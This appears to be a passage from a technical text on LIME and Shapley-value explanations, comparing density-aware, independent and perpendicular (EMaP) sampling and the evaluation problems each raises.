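LIME's default sampler needs only summary statistics for each column, but a generator must be trained on the model's training table or one from a similar population. Someone auditing a company's model from outside may have neither table. If the auditor trains the generator on data about other people, it will produce rows that are plausible for them but perhaps not for the company's customers.

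Even a generator trained on the right data can produce rows where there should be none. Suppose a maternity ward's records cover newborns and their mothers. A VAE's codes form one continuous range, and small changes in a code make small changes in the decoded row, so some codes between a baby's and a mother's must decode to something in between, perhaps a fifteen-year-old who weighs 34 kilograms. Flows have the same limitation, and a sampler that moves halfway to a random code is likely to produce such rows.

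Small decoding errors also matter when the manifold is thin. If two thermometers have a correlation of 0.999, real rows have a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the ridge. A decoder with an error of 0.1 standard deviations in each column would look excellent because it would reproduce 99 per cent of each column's variance, but its rows would be about three times as far from the ridge as real ones. For the linear model with c = 3, this extra variation is enough for the surrogate to recover the importances of 4 and −3 that a realistic sampler was supposed to avoid.

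In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) measured how decoding errors affect a classifier. They encoded and decoded artificial pictures of flowers without adding noise. The classifier gave the rebuilt picture the same class as the original in only 74 per cent of cases. When they also trained the VAE to preserve the classifier's output, the figure rose to 90 per cent. For the other 10 per cent, an explanation would start from a flower that the classifier puts in a different class.

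The same check takes little compute for any table. The user encodes and decodes the instance, then compares the model's outputs for the original and rebuilt rows. The check is most useful for unusual people, because a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the table contributes only about 0.1 per cent of the training loss. The generator can therefore rebuild its members as more ordinary people while barely increasing that loss. Flows always pass this check because they are exactly invertible, but they can still generate too few rows like the rare ones.

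Sampling with language models can also fail. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. *LIME-LLM* warns that its rewrites may be worse for dialects and less common varieties of language. MeLIME's simpler text sampler, which swaps words for similar ones, changed a film review's "elegant technology for the masses" to "elegant technology for wonderful masses", and the classifier became more confident that the review was positive. Botari and colleagues treat this as a fault in the classifier, but people are unlikely to write such a sentence.

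### Circular scores

A standard test of an image explanation removes the pixels the explanation ranks highest and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Ademi and colleagues tried replacing the removed pixels with black, grey, the average colour, blur and in-painting. Each sampler generally did best when the test replaced pixels the same way it did; an explanation built from black patches, for example, predicts well how the model responds to black patches.

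They are therefore reluctant to draw firm conclusions from the test. They still prefer in-painting as the replacement, partly because it accounts for interactions between features and partly because it matches their own method. The second reason reintroduces the circularity.

The thermometer example shows why no choice of replacement is neutral. For the model with c = 3, one explanation gives importances of 4 and −3 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. If the test raises only the second thermometer by one unit, the output falls by 3, as the first explanation predicts, while the second predicts a rise of 0.5. If the test raises both thermometers by one unit, the output rises by 1, as both explanations predict. The first explanation therefore scores better when the test uses impossible rows, but the two score the same when it uses realistic ones.

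R² has the same weakness in most comparisons of samplers. *ABLE*, *VAE-LIME* and CALIME's own tests all score each method on rows from that method's neighbourhood. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that scoring one method on another's samples makes no sense either. Knab and colleagues found that researchers who propose LIME variants often choose measures that confirm the improvement they set out to make.

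The artificial flower pictures avoid the problem because the correct answer is known. Two linear rules determine the class from petal length, colour and other attributes, and the classifier follows them with almost 99 per cent accuracy. Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared each explanation's direction with the nearest rule, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method, which uses the VAE to find the closest point where the class changes and samples around it, scored 0.86. A hybrid that used the VAE with LIME's sampling scored 0.57, and a single linear model for the whole dataset scored 0.40. Both local methods used the same generator, so the difference between their scores came from where they sampled.

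## What is lost when explanations stay on the data

If two columns agree in every real row, only an unrealistic row in which they disagree can show which one the model uses. Density-aware sampling, which makes, selects or weights samples by how likely they are under the data distribution, removes such rows. This protects LIME from the model's undefined outputs, but it also hides part of how the model works.

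### A feature the model ignores

Suppose again that two columns record the same temperature, so x₂ always equals x₁, and let the model be f = x₁, which is the case c = 0 in the earlier family of models. Changing x₂ alone never changes f.

LIME's Gaussian samplers vary x₂ separately from x₁, so the surrogate shows that the model ignores x₂, with the importances of 1 and 0 given earlier. On-manifold samples all satisfy x₁ = x₂, so any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. LIME's ridge penalty then picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about one half each. The surrogate's R² is almost 1 even though it assigns about half of the importance to x₂, which the model never uses.

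Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same function to criticise one kind of Shapley value. A Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. In their example, both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For a row of two ones, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. Learning x₂ first also reveals x₁, so it raises the expected prediction by 0.5, while learning x₂ second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore 0.25, half of the total rise, even though f ignores x₂. If the calculation instead draws the unknown feature's value independently of the known one, the Shapley value of x₂ is zero.

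Defenders of on-manifold explanations reply that f = x₁ and f = x₂ return the same number for every real row. Frye and colleagues argue that models with identical behaviour on the data should get identical explanations, however their formulas are written. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the two ideas behind this dispute. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes f. It is statistically irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. In the temperature table, only x₂ is functionally irrelevant for f = x₁, but each column is statistically irrelevant given the other. Splitting importance evenly between the columns is therefore a reasonable description of where the information lies, but it wrongly implies that the program reads both.

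### When the columns are not identical

Less is lost when the correlation is imperfect. If f = x₁ and the columns differ even slightly, only coefficients of 1 and 0 fit every sample without error, and exact least squares finds them. But LIME does not use exact least squares on all the features, and real models are rarely linear.

The ridge penalty matters when the columns are almost identical or the neighbourhood is small. At a correlation of 0.95, with 5,000 equally weighted samples spread as widely as the data, LIME's default penalty of 1 gives x₂ an importance of only 0.002. If the samples are spread a tenth as widely, its importance rises to 0.14.

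Feature selection can make these explanations more misleading. Suppose a model adds a person's salary and bonus, which are independent and have equal variance. A third column holds a noisy estimate of their total, which the model ignores. If the noise has half the variance of the salary, the estimate's correlation with the model's output on realistic samples is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for salary or bonus. A selection step that adds one feature at a time therefore picks the estimate first. If the user asks for two features, the surrogate gives the estimate an importance of 0.67, gives either salary or bonus 0.33, and omits the other. If LIME sampled each feature independently, the estimate would not be correlated with the total, and LIME would select salary and bonus.

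Curvature can also shift importance to a feature the model ignores, but only under certain conditions. If the realistic samples follow a normal distribution, Agarwal and colleagues' average-slope result still holds. The slope of f in an ignored feature is zero everywhere, so the feature's importance is also zero, apart from sampling noise. Problems arise when the columns have a curved relationship. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ = x₁². If the model is f = x₁² and ignores x₂, every realistic sample also satisfies f = x₂. A linear surrogate then gives x₂ an importance of 1 and x₁ an importance of 0, with a perfect R². With LIME's centred Gaussian sampler, x₂ would instead get an importance of 0, and x₁ would get twice its value at the instance.

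Their simulation shows the same effect with noise. Three of the 18 features had quadratic effects on the outcome, and three others were noisy copies of the squares of those features. Because the Lasso is linear, it assigned importance to the copies, while permutation importance, the column-shuffling method described earlier, assigned it to the features that the true function uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

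Researchers have debated this choice most in the literature on Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two legitimate aims. An explanation can describe either the function a model computes or how its predictions relate to the features as they occur together in the data.

For Shapley values, the difference lies in how the calculation fills in the features whose values are not yet known. Let S be the set of known features:

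interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional version takes the remaining features from the data without regard to the known ones, which can produce impossible rows. The conditional version takes them only from rows that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by arguing that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between age, schooling and income in the world. An analyst can therefore set one input and leave the others alone, even if no real person has the resulting combination of values. This shows that such queries are meaningful experiments on f, but not that f's outputs are meaningful predictions where training left them undefined.

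Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a model of loan defaults from the lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the test could hardly have come out otherwise. The model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear, and for a linear model the interventional value of feature i is

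βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could do better.

Conditional values did better than interventional values in a search for genes. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Interventional values improved when the researchers switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Training the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

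Frye and colleagues describe a test in which off-manifold explanations often fail. They generated rows with 20 features that were all close to 0 or all close to 1, except that in 1 per cent of rows the first five features took the opposite value. An isolation forest identified these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values made far fewer errors. The interventional method mixes values from different rows, which creates new outliers, so it compares one outlier with others. LIME would have the same difficulty, because if it draws each feature independently, only about two samples in a million have all 20 features on the same side.

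This test suits the conditional version because its correct answer concerns broken correlations. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues retrained a random forest on every subset of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The conditional values for the forest closely matched these results. They are therefore a good guide to which features carry information, but the match also shows how little they depend on the particular model.

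A third version follows a causal graph. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), it gives the same results as the interventional version when a hidden common cause links two features. When one feature causes the other, changing the cause also changes its effect. This version therefore needs causal knowledge that neither the model nor the table contains.

Explanations that are faithful to one model can also change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties) all at once. Retraining can produce equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking must change with the model. In their survey of 77 public datasets, retraining made Shapley rankings unstable in 68 per cent. Conditional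 Shapley values do not avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects. Averaging the importances over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 per cent, but required reporting ties.

### What carries over to LIME

A LIME surrogate that learns only from realistic rows cannot distinguish two models that agree on those rows, but one that learns from independently sampled features can.

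The amount of credit does not carry over. Let f = x₁, where both features follow a standard normal distribution, and suppose we explain a row where both equal 1. The table shows how much credit x₂ gets. The LIME columns assume 5,000 equally weighted samples with the same spread as the data, and the default ridge penalty.

| Correlation | Conditional Shapley value | LIME, realistic samples | LIME, independent samples |
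|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A conditional Shapley value measures the information x₂ gives about the prediction, including indirectly through x₁, whereas LIME's regression coefficient measures how the prediction changes with x₂ when x₁ stays fixed. The objection that on-manifold explanations credit unused features is therefore much weaker for LIME than for Shapley values, except in the special cases above.

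Realistic samples do not make LIME true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values also credited body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature through substitutes. LIME with realistic samples would give body mass index almost no credit unless the other features nearly determined it.

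LIME also departs further from the data than interventional Shapley values. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, combines the instance with real background rows. Values from the same row remain consistent with one another, but LIME draws each column separately. The paper applies the choice between model and data to both methods without settling it.

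Choosing a different sampler does not fix every problem with LIME. *Regional Explanations* treats LIME's errors with independent features as a separate problem, because LIME can still credit irrelevant features even though the two aims coincide in that case.

### Perturbing at right angles to the data

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, recommend almost the opposite of density-aware sampling. Their method moves samples away from the data at right angles. In their example, the data lie on a line in a plane, and a model divides the plane into two classes. Samples on the line show only where the model's boundary crosses it. Any boundary through that point fits them equally well, which is the geometric form of the ambiguity between x₁ and x₂. Samples on either side of the line show the boundary's angle.

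EMaP works in five steps:

1. Learn a map from the table to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to preserve the shape of the data.
2. Choose the instance and some training rows from each class as starting points, called pivots.
3. Fit a flat surface to the data manifold around each pivot.
4. Add random noise to the pivot after removing the part of the noise that runs along the surface.
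5. Weight the samples by their distance from the instance on the UMAP map, and fit LIME's surrogate.

The justification is a theorem about shape. Vu and colleagues compare a set of points X with a perturbed set Y by finding the matching between them that best preserves the distances between points:

d(X, Y) = min over matchings of max over i, j of ½ |d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)|

Here yᵢ is the point matched with xᵢ. Suppose X lies in a flat subspace and its pairwise distances are not all equal. For any small enough r, and any way of moving every point by r at right angles to the subspace, there is a way of moving every point by r within the subspace that distorts the distances at least as much:

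d(X, X_perpendicular) ≤ d(X, X_within)

The proof first shows that, for small r, the best matching pairs each point with its own moved copy. If two points each move by r, the distance between them changes by at most 2r, and only if they move directly towards or away from each other. For example, if two points are 1 apart and each moves by 0.1, moving directly apart within the subspace makes the distance 1.2, while moving in opposite directions at right angles to the subspace makes it only 1.02.

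The theorem concerns the worst case, and some movements within the subspace do no damage, such as shifting every point by the same amount. A point within the subspace can also lie off the data manifold. For example, if the data form a spiral on a flat sheet, a step across the sheet can land in the gap between two arms. A density-aware sampler would stay on the arms, but the theorem does not compare EMaP with such a sampler.

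EMaP keeps the shape of the whole data cloud, such as its separate clusters and loops, but moves each sample in a direction in which real data hardly vary. Density-aware sampling keeps each sample plausible, which POMELO made an explicit aim for images. If the inputs are two identical temperature readings, every EMaP sample would have mismatched readings, so the samples would show how f responds to a mismatch, which training left undefined.

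In the experiments, EMaP's samples stay very close to the data. For inputs scaled between 0 and 1, the noise is 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images. When the noise is this small, a ridge penalty has a strong effect on the surrogate. With 1,000 samples and noise of 0.001, LIME's default penalty would shrink the difference between the two temperatures' coefficients to about a thousandth of its true size. For f = x₁, the surrogate would again split the credit almost evenly unless the user lowered the penalty or rescaled the noise.

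Noise perpendicular to the subspace preserved the clusters and loops better than noise within it on three tables and two image collections. On four sets of product reviews, EMaP recovered more of the words used by logistic regression models than LIME did. On images of digits and clothing, it predicted how the model responds to changes with less error than the other black-box methods. When Vu and colleagues erased the highest-ranked pixels, EMaP clearly beat LIME on clothing but did about as well on digits. After about four minutes of setup, each explanation took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, about twice as long as with LIME.

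The tests on tables measured only the shape of the samples and how easily a classifier could tell them from real rows. They were harder to tell from real rows than LIME's samples were. Neither result shows that the importances improved. The three tables also contained only zeros and ones, which any noise turns into fractions.

### Matching the samples to the purpose

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, argue that LIME and similar methods leave unspecified which question their explanations answer, although the neighbourhood determines what those explanations mean. In their example, a customer refused credit may want to know how she differs from similar customers who were approved, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination.

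**Explaining a decision to the person affected.** Chen and colleagues prefer interventional values here, because these values identify inputs that change the model's output. But when an applicant changes her circumstances, several inputs can change at once. Paying off a loan, for example, may change her total debt, debt-to-income ratio and number of open accounts. An explanation based on impossible rows may show an effect she cannot obtain. Realistic samples are the better default, provided the explanation reports closely correlated columns as a group. For the two temperatures, the separate importances are 1 + c and −c. Retraining can change c, but the sum is always 1. Anyone advising the applicant should first run the model on a complete row that describes her proposed change.

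Realistic samples also suit a regulator who wants to know how a model treats real people, since a developer can build a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. But conditional Shapley values are better than LIME for finding proxies for a sensitive feature.

An engineer debugging a model needs to know what f does with each input, so independent samples are more useful. If the second thermometer starts to read too high, the prediction of the model with c = 3 falls, while that of f = x₁ stays the same. Realistic samples cannot distinguish these models because they preserve the correlation that the fault breaks. Refitting the surrogate without the implausible samples and comparing the coefficients also helps.

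A density-aware sampler produces few rare rows, and independent sampling adds many that will never occur, so neither is right by default for predicting a model's behaviour on unusual inputs. It is better to sample the unusual conditions the user expects. For a failing sensor, this means changing one column and leaving the others alone. For a clinic that will begin to treat older patients, it means using complete records from such patients, or realistic simulations of them. LIME can then describe what the model will do with these inputs, but only observed outcomes can show whether its predictions are correct.
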